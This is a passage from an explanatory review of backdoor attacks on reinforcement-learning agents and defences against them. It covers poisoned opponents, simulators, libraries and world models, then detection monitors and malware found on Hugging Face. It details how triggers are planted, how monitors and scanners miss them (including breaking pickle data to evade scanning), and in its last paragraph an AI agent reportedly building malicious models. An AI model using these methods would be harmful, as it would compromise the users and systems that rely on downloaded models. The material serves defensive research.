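4. If the learner also does nothing for four steps, the opponent starts to lose on purpose. Once it has given away a set amount of reward, it goes back to playing normally. If the learner does anything else, the opponent goes back to normal play at once.

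The opponent has a separate policy for losing quickly. In Pong, it avoids the ball. In Boxing, it stops punching and moves its head into the other player's fist. In Surround, where players must avoid walls, it steers into the nearest wall.

The learner's own training algorithm then teaches it to stand still after the trigger. Suppose a Pong rally is worth 1 point to the winner and −1 to the loser, and the learner wins half of them. If it keeps playing after the trigger, its expected return is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. If it stands still and the opponent deliberately loses the point 20 steps later, its return with a discount factor of 0.99 is 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82. Standing still is therefore the better choice against this opponent. After training, any other opponent who knows the trigger can use it and then play to win.

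Liu and colleagues tested the attack on three Atari games, with two learning algorithms and two kinds of network. One network saw only the last ten frames, while the other also had a memory of earlier ones. These are the results for agents trained with PPO:

| Game | Network | Triggers that worked | Return without triggers | Return with frequent triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | No memory | 34.4% | 15.3 | 9.4 |
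| Pong | Memory | 48.0% | 14.1 | 3.7 |
| Boxing | No memory | 35.0% | 87.6 | 57.1 |
| Boxing | Memory | 91.3% | 82.6 | 13.1 |
| Surround | No memory | 67.3% | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Surround | Memory | 83.2% | 9.0 | 0.7 |

The paper's headline figures are a peak success rate above 90% and an 80% fall in the victim's return. Only Boxing agents with memory reached a success rate above 90%. Their return fell by 84% when the opponent gave the trigger in 30% of its steps, but by only 9% when it did so in 5% of them.

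A 34% success rate is still much better than chance, because it counts only complete four-move sequences. Without the trigger, an attacked Surround agent produced that sequence only 0.7% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that memory helps the attack because the reward arrives some time after the learner stands still. They also expect the attack to work best in games such as Boxing, where players affect each other constantly.

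For comparison, they ran Wang and colleagues' attack on the same Boxing agent. It succeeded only slightly more often, 93.6% of the time, even though it lets the attacker construct the victim's policy directly.

The attack also worked in a four-player version of Pong, with 42.1% success against a single victim. When the attacker was the victim's teammate, it punished the wrong response instead of rewarding the right one, and succeeded 41.7% of the time. In Simple Push, a game with continuous movements, the success rate was 78.0%, but even without the trigger the victim played much worse than a normal agent, with an average return of −42.7 compared with −24.4.

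### How visible the losing opponent is

In the main experiments, the opponent had a 3% chance of starting a trigger, which Liu and colleagues describe as 3% data corruption. If that chance applies at every step of normal play, as their pseudocode suggests, the opponent plays for an average of 33 steps and then stands still for four. It would spend about a tenth of its time on triggers, not counting the points it gives away.

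Liu and colleagues argue that the user would struggle to notice the attack, since training statistics such as average return and game length look normal. But in their detailed comparison, which uses only a 1% chance of triggering, attacked Surround agents played games 48% longer than clean ones (1,837 steps on average, compared with 1,241). In Pong, an agent without memory averaged 18.9 points after clean training and 15.3 after an attack with the 3% setting. A user with no clean run for comparison could attribute the lower score to the random seed.

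The success rate seems to vary a good deal. In tests of different move patterns in Pong, the same combination of trigger and response appears twice, once with 67.3% success and once with 39.7%. Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The opponent also has to track its rewards and switch between policies, so the attacker must package program code with the network's weights. A user who accepts only weights in safetensors would not get a working copy of this attack. Liu and colleagues leave hiding these functions inside a network to future research.

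### A simulator with unreliable controls

Every agent needs an environment, even in a game like Breakout that has no opponent. Robot agents usually train in a simulator because practising on a real robot is slow and a fall can break the robot. In many setups, the simulator only receives an action and returns the next observation. The user's own code calculates the reward, so a dishonest simulator developer can neither see nor change the reward.

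*Beware Untrusted Simulators* presents an attack called Daze that works under these conditions. The simulator occasionally adds a trigger to an observation. If the agent responds with the attacker's chosen action, the simulator removes the trigger and lets the agent choose again. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces its next few actions with random ones, for eight steps in the Atari experiments.

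Random actions usually lead to low rewards, whatever the task. This is why the attacker doesn't need to know what the user is rewarding. Let Q(s, a) be the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s. With n possible actions,

max Q(s, a) ≥ [Q(s, a₁) + Q(s, a₂) + … + Q(s, aₙ)] ÷ n,

because the best item in a list is never worse than the average. Suppose the four buttons in Breakout have expected returns of 10, 6, 4 and 4. A random press is worth 6 on average, while an agent that keeps control can get 10. Obeying the trigger therefore saves the agent 4 points.

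The paper proves that an agent which plays perfectly in the altered simulator will always take the attacker's chosen action when the trigger appears, and will also play perfectly in the normal simulator. The proof assumes that random actions are never part of the best strategy. It also applies only to perfect play, which real training seldom reaches, so the experiments are more informative about practice.

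They covered three simulated robots from MuJoCo, a standard physics simulator, two custom robot tasks and four Atari games. The trigger appeared in 1% of training steps for the robots and 0.3% for the Atari games. Each result is an average over five training runs:

| Task | Attack success rate | Return without the trigger | Normal agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 1,627.8 | 1,736.3 |
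| Hopper | 94.1% | 2,321.5 | 2,085.4 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Intersection (robot car) | 92.3% | 226.7 | 238.4 |
| Waiter (serving robot) | 93.2% | 392.7 | 441.3 |
| Q*bert | 99.3% | 18,052 | 17,322 |
| Frogger | 99.9% | 479.8 | 380.4 |
| Pacman | 99.4% | 591.8 | 628.7 |
| Breakout | 97.6% | 465.6 | 476.5 |

The Breakout agents trained for 15 million steps, so they saw the trigger about 45,000 times and spent about 28,500 more steps without control of the paddle. Their ordinary score was only 2% below normal. For Breakout agents trained with deep Q-learning, the success rate was 74.1% but varied widely between runs. It rose to 90.1% when the trigger appeared in 1% of steps.

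Daze was slightly less reliable on Breakout than two earlier attacks that do tamper with rewards, which succeeded every time. On the MuJoCo robots it did far better than the two attacks in the comparison, neither of which succeeded more than 65.5% of the time. This is weak evidence that those methods are worse in general, because they were designed for games with a small set of discrete actions and had to be adapted to continuous motor commands.

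The MuJoCo trigger was also artificial, because it was an extra number at the end of the observation that a real robot's sensors would not supply. The two custom tasks used a more realistic trigger, a small plus-shaped object in the robot's view.

### From the simulator to two real robots

The Daze team then ran the policies from the two custom tasks on real robots. In Intersection, a small wheeled robot had to wait for another robot to pass before crossing. In Waiter, a robot had to carry a ball on a plate to a table without dropping it. The trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hung from the ceiling.

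When the foam was in view, the first robot accelerated into the other one. The second turned sharply left and dropped the ball. A backdoor that a policy learns in a simulator can therefore work on a physical robot, with a trigger that costs almost nothing to make.

The conditions were favourable, however. The team gave the simulator and the real test area nearly identical dimensions and flat walls to block out the background. They also varied the trigger's size and position during training so that the policy would recognise it. The paper documents the physical tests with videos and graphs of the robots' movements but gives no success rate for them. The 92.3% and 93.2% in the table come from the simulated versions.

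A user might notice foam crosses appearing in a simulator, but an attacker could disguise them as domain randomisation, a common technique that varies the simulator's colours, objects and physics so that the policy can cope with the real world. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* recommends using a simulator whose code the user can inspect, but acknowledges that an inspection can miss things.

### A tampered rollout buffer

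A learning library's rollout buffer stores recent observations, actions and rewards from the game until the algorithm uses them to adjust the network's weights. Few users look at its code. In TrojanentRL, Vyas and colleagues replaced the buffer in a widely used type of learning algorithm with a malicious one.

The tampered buffer adds a small white mark to the corner of a few observations and changes the rewards stored with them to favour the attacker's action. It leaves the other observations unaltered, and the network learns the backdoor along with the game. For Breakout, the buffer altered 0.025% of training steps, the same share as TrojDRL. Unlike in TrojDRL, the attacker never accesses the user's training script.

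Vyas and colleagues tested TrojanentRL on the six games they used for InfrectroRL:

| Game | Clean performance | Loss of return under the trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100.00% | 100.00% | 97.20% |
| Breakout | 97.80% | 40.80% | 29.86% |
| Qbert | 89.52% | 70.88% | 31.30% |
| Space Invaders | 98.00% | 77.89% | 23.46% |
| Seaquest | 75.83% | 98.67% | 96.74% |
| Beam Rider | 91.27% | 92.20% | 100.00% |

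In three of the games, the trigger rarely produced the action the attacker wanted. In Breakout it did so 29.86% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from random play. The trigger still cut the agent's return by 40.80%, so the attacker could disrupt the agent's play but not control it. In Seaquest the trigger worked well, but the agent also lost about a quarter of its return in ordinary play.

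Vyas and colleagues report that TrojanentRL matches or beats TrojDRL, and it does on most of their measurements. Breakout is an exception, where TrojDRL cut the agent's return by 53.13%. BadRL, another attack that needs access to the training code, cut the return by 95.43% and had a success rate of 89.92%.

The abstract describes TrojanentRL as a backdoor that "survives full model retraining", but Vyas and colleagues did not test this. They argue that a user who retrains will probably use the same library, whose buffer will plant the backdoor again. This is plausible, but someone who retrains from scratch with a clean copy of the library should get a clean agent.

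Anyone who can change a user's library can also make it run any other code, such as a program that steals passwords. For most attackers, that would be simpler and more profitable than making an agent fail at Breakout. The advantage of a backdoor is that it remains in the trained weights after the user removes the library. If the user then publishes the agent, the backdoor spreads to people who never installed the tampered code, and the agent's files may contain no trace of the buffer.

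Attackers have tampered with general software in this way. Vyas and colleagues mention torchtriton, a malicious package on PyPI, but give no example of a real attack on a reinforcement learning component.

### Pretrained world models

A simulator can also be a neural network, called a world model, that learns from recordings how an environment behaves. It compresses each observation into an internal state, a list of numbers, and predicts how that state will change after each action. An agent can then practise in imagined games or plan by comparing the predicted results of many possible action sequences.

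In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) put backdoors in both kinds of world model. The attacker controls only the published weights. The victim chooses the task and the rewards, trains or runs the controller on clean data, and doesn't see the trigger until the attacker uses it.

For agents that practise in imagined games, the attacker trains the world model to make this quantity small:

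L = L_clean + β(L_enc + L_loop + L_trap + L_sticky)

L_clean is the ordinary prediction error, and β sets the weight on the four attack terms:

- L_enc falls as the model gives every image that contains the trigger the same internal state, which the attacker has chosen.
- L_loop falls as the attacker's target action keeps the model in that state.
- L_trap falls as every other action from that state leads to a second state, where the agent can expect little reward.
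- L_sticky falls as the second state becomes harder to leave.

The attacker picks a first state that agents also reach in normal training, so the victim's agent learns from clean data that only the target action is safe there. When the trigger later appears, the model outputs that state and the agent takes the target action, even though it was never rewarded for responding to the trigger.

On Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, agents that used the backdoored world model had an average return of 961 without the trigger and 42 with it. Agents that used a clean world model scored 958, and in a separate test the trigger had no effect on one of them. On Cheetah, a simulated running robot, the trigger cut the return from 861 to less than 1. The attack was more noticeable on a four-legged robot, where the return without the trigger was 519, compared with 697 for a clean model. On that robot,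 the attack controlled only 8 of the 12 motor commands.

The attacker does not need to know the victim's exact task. Riaño and colleagues prepared one model for walking and then used it to train an agent to run. The trigger moved two of the six joints opposite to the intended direction, but the return still fell from 445 to 40.

The attacker needs to know how the victim will use the model, because planning requires a different version of the attack. In four planning tasks, the backdoored model's success rate without the trigger was 1 to 8 percentage points lower than a clean model's. In one of these tasks, pushing an object, the success rate fell from 82% without the trigger to 1.3% with it.

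Moderate fine-tuning on clean data did not remove the backdoor from the Walker agents. Their return afterwards was 952 without the trigger and 17 with it. Much more aggressive fine-tuning removed the backdoor, but the agents' return without the trigger fell to about 670.

Attacks through world models are the only ones in this group that need no malicious code, so a safetensors file could carry one. Few people are exposed to them yet. Riaño and colleagues chose their two test systems partly because hardly any public world models come with everything needed to control a robot. They expect people to share more world models as these become too expensive for most laboratories to train.

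### Which routes retraining closes

| Route | What the attacker must control | What the victim downloads | Does retraining remove the backdoor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | The opponent's policies and the code that switches between them | A practice opponent | Probably, from scratch with other opponents. Further training against normal players cut trigger success from 83.2% to 69.5% |
| Simulator | The simulator's code | A simulator | Probably, but only in a different simulator |
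| Library code | One component, such as the rollout buffer | A learning library | Probably, but only with a clean copy of the library |
| World model | The world model's weights | A pretrained world model | Not with a new agent on the same model. Aggressive fine-tuning of the model worked but harmed ordinary performance |

The three "probably" answers are inferences from how the attacks work. Replacing the tampered part and retraining from scratch should remove the backdoor, but the user has to know which part was tampered with. A user who suspects the agent and retrains it with the same downloads will probably get the same backdoor.

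Only the simulator attack has worked on physical robots, and only in a room that closely matched the simulator. The opponent attack relies on the victim recognising another player's movements, which is easy in Pong because every frame is clean and both paddles are always visible. Nobody has shown that a self-driving car could learn a backdoor from simulated traffic and then respond to a real car that performs the trigger. Riaño and colleagues did not test printed or other physical triggers for world models, and TrojanentRL's results are all from Atari games.

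All four studies also assume that the victim chooses the attacker's download. That is a large assumption for someone training a Breakout agent, who will probably use the standard game and a well-known library that many people have examined. It is more realistic for someone who needs a simulator for an unusual robot, or a strong opponent for an obscure game, and can find only one.

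## Testing a downloaded policy for hidden behaviour

Someone who suspects a backdoor in a downloaded Breakout agent can copy the weights, play the unmodified game and record how the network responds. But they didn't see the training, don't know what the trigger looks like, and usually can't afford to train a replacement. Vyas and colleagues describe the user in roughly these terms in their 2024 paper, and add that the user can't run heavy computations while the agent is working. Researchers have designed several defences for people in this position, but most require more than such a user has.

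### What clean test games can prove

The obvious test is to play many games and count the failures. Suppose the user counts any score under 50 as a failure, and the agent fails each game with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n games without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 3/n, this comes to about 5%:

(1 − 3/n)ⁿ ≈ e⁻³ ≈ 0.05

After 1,000 games without a failure, the user can be 95% confident that the agent fails in fewer than 3 games per 1,000. This estimate follows from what statisticians call the rule of three. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 games without a failure.

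The rule covers only games like the ones in the test. A clean test never contains the trigger, but the attacker decides how often it appears once the agent is in use. Vyas and colleagues' normal and backdoored lava-maze agents looked alike over 1,000 clean games, and another 10,000 would probably not have revealed a difference.

A user could also test possible triggers. A 3-by-3 square fits in 82 × 82 = 6,724 positions on an 84-by-84 screen, so testing a white square in every position takes 6,724 games, which is manageable. But if each of the nine pixels can have any of 256 shades, there are 256⁹ ≈ 4.7 × 10²¹ different squares for each position, which is too many to test.

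### Filtering what the policy sees

Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, leave the policy unchanged and clean its observations instead. The user plays some games without an attacker and saves the screens. A standard calculation then finds the directions in which the screens vary, meaning the patterns of pixels that brighten and darken together. The directions with the most variation form a "safe subspace", and the filter removes everything else from each new observation:

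s_safe = UUᵀs

Here s is the observation written as a list of numbers, and the columns of U are the safe directions.

For example, a game screen might have only three pixels. The corner pixel is black in every clean game, while the ball and paddle pixels vary, so the safe directions cover the ball and the paddle but not the corner. If an attacker turns the corner white, the filter changes the observation from (1, 0.9, 0.6) to (0, 0.9, 0.6), so the trigger never reaches the policy.

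The proof assumes that the trigger lies outside the safe subspace. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) makes the same assumption for agents that help to run mobile phone networks. It uses 2,048 clean observations by default, but the agents recovered fully even with only eight. The filter can therefore work with very few clean observations when the assumption holds.

An attacker need not satisfy the assumption. Vyas and colleagues tested the filter on their Breakout agent whose trigger is a missing tile in the wall. They call this an in-distribution trigger because it arranges ordinary game elements in a way that almost never occurs. In driving, such a trigger could be an odd combination of traffic lights and lane markings.

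The filter removed a white square from the corner of the screen but left the missing tile unchanged, and the agent's score did not recover. The pixels in the wall change whenever the ball breaks a brick, so the safe subspace has to include them. Such a filter can remove changes to pixels that are normally constant, but it can't easily remove an unusual combination of pixels that normally vary. Vyas and colleagues used up to 32,768 clean observations and tried safe subspaces of up to 28,000 dimensions, almost the full 28,224, without finding a setting that worked.

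They also report that the filter ran for several days, longer than the agent took to train. In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) needed only 2.2 hours, perhaps because they collected ten clean games. Playing 1,000 games still took 77 minutes with the filter, compared with 14 minutes without it.

The filter may also harm a good agent. In Yu and colleagues' test, it cut the ordinary Breakout score from 445 to 212, a loss of about 52%. In *BIRD*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023) measured a drop of about the same proportion, from 298 to 142. But Vyas and colleagues found that an agent facing the white square kept its performance when the safe subspace had 20,000 dimensions, so the damage may depend on the settings.

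### Searching for the trigger

An attacker who plants a backdoor with false rewards teaches the agent to expect a high reward when the trigger appears. BIRD, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, uses that expectation as a clue. It therefore needs the agent's value network, which estimates future reward, as well as the agent's policy and a clean copy of the game. A deep Q-learning agent such as epsil's already makes these estimates.

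The method has four steps:

1. Search for a change to the screen that makes the agent expect as much reward as possible. Penalties steer the search towards small, compact patches.
2. Play the game with the patch on screen and count the real points. A normal agent should do about as well as before, or better.
3. If the score collapses, find the 10 to 30 units in the network that respond most strongly to the patch, and reset them to zero.
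4. Retrain the whole network with the patch sometimes present, using the real rewards. A constraint keeps the agent's choices on clean screens close to the old ones.

To decide whether the score has collapsed, BIRD computes

φ = (score with the patch − score without it) ÷ largest possible difference

and flags the agent if φ is −0.9 or lower. If the score drops from 400 to 20 and the largest possible difference is 400, φ is −0.95 and BIRD flags the agent. This is a strict threshold. A backdoor that costs the agent three-quarters of its score would give about −0.75 and pass, even if the search found the exact trigger.

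Chen and colleagues tested detection in nine settings, each with five backdoored agents and five clean ones. They report F1 scores, which account for both missed backdoors and false alarms and equal 1 when there are neither. BIRD scored 0.909 on the Atari game Qbert. On You-Shall-Not-Pass, a two-player game in which the opponent's moves are the trigger, it scored 0.667, the same as if it had labelled all ten agents backdoored.

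The removal steps worked well on Breakout. They raised the average score from 8 to 269 with the trigger on screen, and from 298 to 320 without it. Fine-tuning the agent on clean games raised the score with the trigger only to 10.6, presumably because nothing in those games activated the backdoor. Yu and colleagues got a much better result from direct retraining, which raised the score with the trigger from 33 to 309, so further training can help. None of these methods works if the user retrains with the tampered library that planted the backdoor.

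*PolicyCleanse* (Guo et al., 2023) addresses backdoors that an opponent's moves activate. The method checks for a noticeable fall in the agent's accumulated reward several steps after activation, then trains the agent to unlearn the response.

SHINE (Yuan et al., 2024) identifies the trigger using explanation techniques, which show which moments and parts of the screen led to an outcome. It then retrains the agent, as BIRD does. According to *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026), SHINE needs a complete episode before it can pick out the suspicious steps. It can therefore help people study an attack afterwards, but it is too late to stop, for example, a car from turning into traffic.

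### Backdoors that survive both repairs

In their 2025 paper, Vyas and colleagues applied BIRD and SHINE to agents attacked in two ways: with TrojDRL, which plants a backdoor through false rewards, and with InfrectroRL, which edits the finished weights. These are the average returns after each repair:

| Game | TrojDRL, after BIRD | TrojDRL, after SHINE | InfrectroRL, after BIRD | InfrectroRL, after SHINE |
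|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.0 | 20.9 | −19.9 | −20.4 |
| Breakout | 275.0 | 330.0 | 16.9 | 5.0 |
| Space Invaders | 548.0 | 545.0 | 263.5 | 190.0 |

Both methods repaired the TrojDRL agents but not the InfrectroRL agents. In Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, these agents still lost nearly every point. In Space Invaders they did somewhat better, but scored far below the 600 or so that a normal agent earns.

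Vyas and colleagues blame the defences' focus on finding triggers in the agent's observations. BIRD probably also fails for a simpler reason. InfrectroRL never changes the rewards, so the agent has not learned to expect high reward from the trigger, and BIRD's search relies on that expectation. Chen and colleagues recognise a related problem, that an attacker could publish a backdoored policy with a harmless value network.

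Fine-tuning on clean games probably wouldn't help either. The units that InfrectroRL takes over output zero on ordinary screens, and the usual training method barely changes the weights of such units, if at all.

### Watching the network's activations

A trigger that blends into the game may still produce unusual activity inside the network. Vyas and colleagues tested this idea in their 2024 paper, using agents trained for 60 million frames in the lava maze rather than Breakout. The trigger was a few extra lava squares that formed a cross with the main river of lava. Lava appears in every maze, so this trigger too was in-distribution.

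They recorded how strongly each of 256 units in the policy network responded when the agent could see the cross, and compared this with that unit's response to the goal. Many units responded differently. They then built a simple monitor from 64 units. For each unit, the monitor stores the range between the 2nd and 98th percentiles of its activations over 10,000 games without a trigger. During a new game, it counts the activations outside these ranges and raises an alarm if there are too many. The agent could then stop or hand over to a person.

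The monitor needs very little computing power once its ranges are set. The best of nine versions, each tried with 80 alarm thresholds, detected 92% of the games with a trigger and raised false alarms in 3% of the others. Vyas and colleagues could compare the versions because they had games with the trigger. A user who has only clean games can measure the false alarms but can't tell which threshold catches the most attacks.

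A false-alarm rate of 3% is also less impressive than it sounds, because attacks are likely to be rare. Suppose the trigger appears in one game in 10,000, and the user plays a million games:

| Games | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With the trigger | 100 | 92 |
| Without the trigger | 999,900 | 29,997 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 30,089 |

Only 92 of the 30,089 alarms, or about one in 327, are real. Someone checking each alarm by hand would probably stop paying attention long before finding a real one. If the trigger appeared in one game in 100, roughly one alarm in four would be real.

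At the lower rate, half the alarms would be real only if the monitor raised a false alarm in about one clean game in 10,900. By the rule of three, showing that it is this reliable would take nearly 33,000 clean games without a false alarm. False alarms matter less when the response causes little disruption, such as a warehouse robot pausing for a second. If a car hands control to its driver at each alarm, a 3% false-alarm rate means an unnecessary handover on about one trip in 33.

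### Monitors published in 2026

Guo and Huang's PolicyGuard needs no access to the policy's weights. It uses 20,000 clean games to train a statistical model of which sequences of observations and actions are normal for the agent. The model also estimates its own uncertainty, and high uncertainty about a new step suggests that the agent is behaving unusually. Because the model takes a complete game as input, PolicyGuard joins the steps so far to the endings of recorded clean games, which lets it check each step as it happens.

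On Breakout, PolicyGuard rated a triggered step as more suspicious than an ordinary one 86.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Averaged over four two-player games, the figure was 85.9%, compared with 71.8% for PolicyCleanse. Against Q-Inception, a newer attack, PolicyGuard caught 79.6% of the triggered steps on Breakout but also flagged 9.7% of the ordinary ones. At that rate, an agent that stopped at each alarm would hardly be able to play.

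PolicyGuard outperformed its rivals when Guo and Huang hid the backdoor in a separate policy that a simple "if" statement switched on. Several other methods dropped to the level of guessing, while PolicyGuard scored 87.8% on Breakout. This is a hopeful sign for detecting attacks such as InfrectroRL, because PolicyGuard examines the agent's behaviour, not how the backdoor was inserted.

BehaviorGuard, from Yu and colleagues, watches the probabilities that the policy gives to each action. It compares them with their usual values:

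D = ½ × Σ [(p − μ) ÷ σ]²

A step's score is half the sum of ((p − μ)/σ)² over all actions, where p is an action's current probability, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean play. Suppose each of the four Breakout actions has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A step with probabilities of 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15 scores ½ × (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) = 1. If a trigger makes the agent choose "do nothing" with probability 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.05, the score is ½ × (36 + 4 + 4 + 4) = 24.

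When the score stays above the clean 95th percentile for five steps in a row, BehaviorGuard starts replacing about half of the agent's actions with reference actions, the most common actions at the same time step in normal play. With the trigger present, this raised the agent's Breakout score from 33 to 518.

It is surprising that this works so well, because a move that suited the ball's position in one game may be wrong in another. The test games may have been unusually alike. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that BehaviorGuard may need new reference data when conditions change, and that they have not tested it against attackers who deliberately keep the score low. Neither their main experiments nor Guo and Huang's include InfrectroRL.

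### Who can afford to test

Yu and colleagues timed four defences on an RTX 5090, a high-end graphics card. The times come from tests on four Atari games and cover preparation plus 1,000 games. The Breakout scores are for agents attacked with TrojDRL:

| Defence | Time | Breakout score without the trigger | Breakout score with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 minutes | 445 | 33 |
| Subspace filter | 2.2 hours | 212 | 221 |
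| BIRD | 1.3 hours | 478 | 404 |
| SHINE | 6.8 hours | 506 | 571 |
| BehaviorGuard | 35 minutes | 465 | 518 |

Yu and colleagues have a stake in how BehaviorGuard compares. The scores also vary by more than 100 points between games for every defence except the filter.

SLM Lab trains a respectable Breakout agent from scratch in 2 to 3 hours on a rented graphics processor. Someone with an RTX 5090 could therefore train their own agent in less time than SHINE takes to check a downloaded one, and would have much less reason to worry about a backdoor.

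Downloading and testing an agent, rather than training one, saves more when the agent takes a lot of computation to train. Perciatelli, the balloon agent, trained for 40 days on many machines, so a university laboratory could spend a day testing it and still use far less computation than training it would take. But the tests also take longer for such agents, because most tests need hundreds or thousands of complete runs in the simulator.

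People with the least computing power save the most by downloading an agent but are the least able to test it. A hobbyist with an old laptop can run the agent through a few hundred clean games, but these will not expose a well-chosen trigger. The activation monitor is light enough to run on that laptop, but setting it up takes 10,000 clean games, and someone must then decide how to handle the false alarms.

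Other approaches are even less practical for ordinary users. TrojAI, a competition backed by two United States government agencies, supplies 300 agents for building and testing backdoor detectors, and Vyas and colleagues consider training that many agents beyond the resources of ordinary users. PolicyGuard uses 20,000 clean games of up to 200 steps each, or as many as 4 million steps, compared with 10 million for the Breakout agent's entire training.

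## Attacks found on public hubs and how common they are

Researchers made all the backdoored policies described so far, to test attacks and defences. Criminals also upload harmful files to model hubs, but the files caught so far are much cruder and carry ordinary malware that steals passwords, mines cryptocurrency or lets an attacker control the computer.

### MalHug's search of Hugging Face

The most detailed count is in *Models Are Codes* by Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024). They built a tool called MalHug and ran it for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face that Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, keeps on its own servers. They could examine 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets in the copy. The datasets matter because some come with a loading script, which at the time ran automatically when a user opened the dataset.

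The search had five steps:

1. MalHug takes each risky model file apart without running it, and collects the datasets' loading scripts.
2. It picks out code that calls functions on a list of risky ones, such as those that run system commands or open network connections.
3. It follows data through the code. A program that reads the computer's settings and then passes them to a network function is more suspicious than one that does only one of these things.
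4. It looks for known patterns, such as commands that attackers commonly use to take over a machine.
5. Researchers read what is left and decide whether it is malicious.

The list of risky functions would have been nearly useless by itself. One function on it, `getattr`, which looks up part of a Python object by name, appeared 3,775 times in the model files, and Zhao and colleagues found no malicious use of it.

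They ended up with 91 malicious models and 9 malicious dataset scripts, uploaded between March 2022 and June 2024. Of the models, 76 used pickle or a close relative and 15 used Keras's Lambda layers. The rate for models is

91 ÷ 705,991 ≈ 1.3 per 10,000.

Leaving out the 133,058 repositories with no model in them raises the rate to 1.6 per 10,000. The choice of what to count matters much more for datasets. Nine of the 176,386 datasets were malicious, or about one in 20,000, but only 6,578 had a loading script, and about one in 730 of those was malicious.

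More than 55% of the models used pickle-based formats, which can carry an attack, but only about one in 4,800 of those models was malicious.

### What the malicious models did

A model called baller10 opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's that lets the attacker send commands. Its uploader, star23, published ten malicious models, which connected to servers in countries including Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland. The descriptions said the models were for research and warned people not to download them, but the connections worked.

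One of the dataset scripts closed the Chrome browser, copied its saved passwords and cookies, and sent them to a remote server. Another sent its author the user's name and a list of the programs running on the machine.

The 91 models include some harmless demonstrations by researchers, so the rate of real attacks is lower than 1.3 per 10,000. A single account uploaded ten of the 91, so one uploader can noticeably change the total.

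It isn't always possible to tell a demonstration from an attack. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two more models with reverse shells, one of them named ballr7. The security company ReversingLabs found them after they had apparently spent more than eight months on the hub. Its researcher thought they looked like a test of a new method, partly because they didn't imitate any popular model. Researchers at JFrog, another security company, pointed out that a demonstration doesn't normally need to open a victim's machine to outsiders.

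The one new part of the method was that the uploader had deliberately broken the pickle data just after the harmful instructions. Python carries out the instructions in order, so the harmful ones ran before it reached the break, but Hugging Face's scanner stopped with an error and did not report them. Zhao and colleagues had seen no attempts to evade analysis in 2024 but did not rule them out, and MalHug may have missed models that used such tricks.

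### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal details in text. Soon afterwards an account named Open-OSS published what looked like the same model. The AI security company HiddenLayer reported in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) that the description copied OpenAI's almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on other systems.

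`loader.py` printed fake training messages to look like a normal loading program. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. Because the command was on another site, the attacker could replace it without changing anything on Hugging Face. The command installed a program that copied browser passwords, Discord logins, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. On Linux and macOS, it failed without showing an error.

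The victims here followed instructions on the page to start a program, so the attack did not depend on an unsafe model format. PyTorch's restricted loader and safetensors protect people who load a model, so they would not have stopped it.

The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names made up of either a first name, a surname and three digits, or an adjective, a noun and four digits. Nobody has published an estimate of how many real people ran the file.

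Some of the same accounts followed a user called anthfu, who on 24 April had uploaded six repositories with almost the same loader. The repositories' names imitated those of other language models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Imitations of Qwen2

In September 2026, somebody began to publish fake copies of Qwen2, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The fakes imitated the small versions, which are handy for checking that a new server works. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*, reports that the security company Pluto Security traced 31 malicious repositories to seven accounts. The attacker targeted people who run models on GPU servers, which can also mine cryptocurrency.

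The attack worked only on users who had agreed to run remote code. The most popular repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model. Its script installed a mining program disguised as part of Linux, removed any rival miners and restarted the program if someone stopped it. Some versions also opened a reverse shell, so deleting the miner did not necessarily make the server safe.

Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, removed the accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared a few days later. Hugging Face's automatic scanners had not flagged the most popular repository because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and its code was an ordinary Python script.

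By 28 October that repository had 28,412 downloads, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. Pluto Security warned that the download count isn't a count of infected servers. The attacker's main cryptocurrency wallet, which had received about US$5,000, is better evidence of harm. The researchers also saw nine machines, probably from one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed.

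*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes an earlier repository, from March, that also claimed to hold a Qwen2 model but instead held a 10.2 kB pickle file that opened a reverse shell. Even a small language model takes up many megabytes, so a careful user could have spotted the problem from the file size, but people had downloaded the file 108 times in three days. Each scanner on Hugging Face had either found no issue or not yet finished.

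### Malicious models made by an AI agent

On 24 November 2026 a new account published a supposed language model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's investigation. JFrog concluded with high confidence that ARTEX, an AI agent for carrying out cyberattacks, had built, uploaded and tested the model. JFrog has not identified the person directing the agent.

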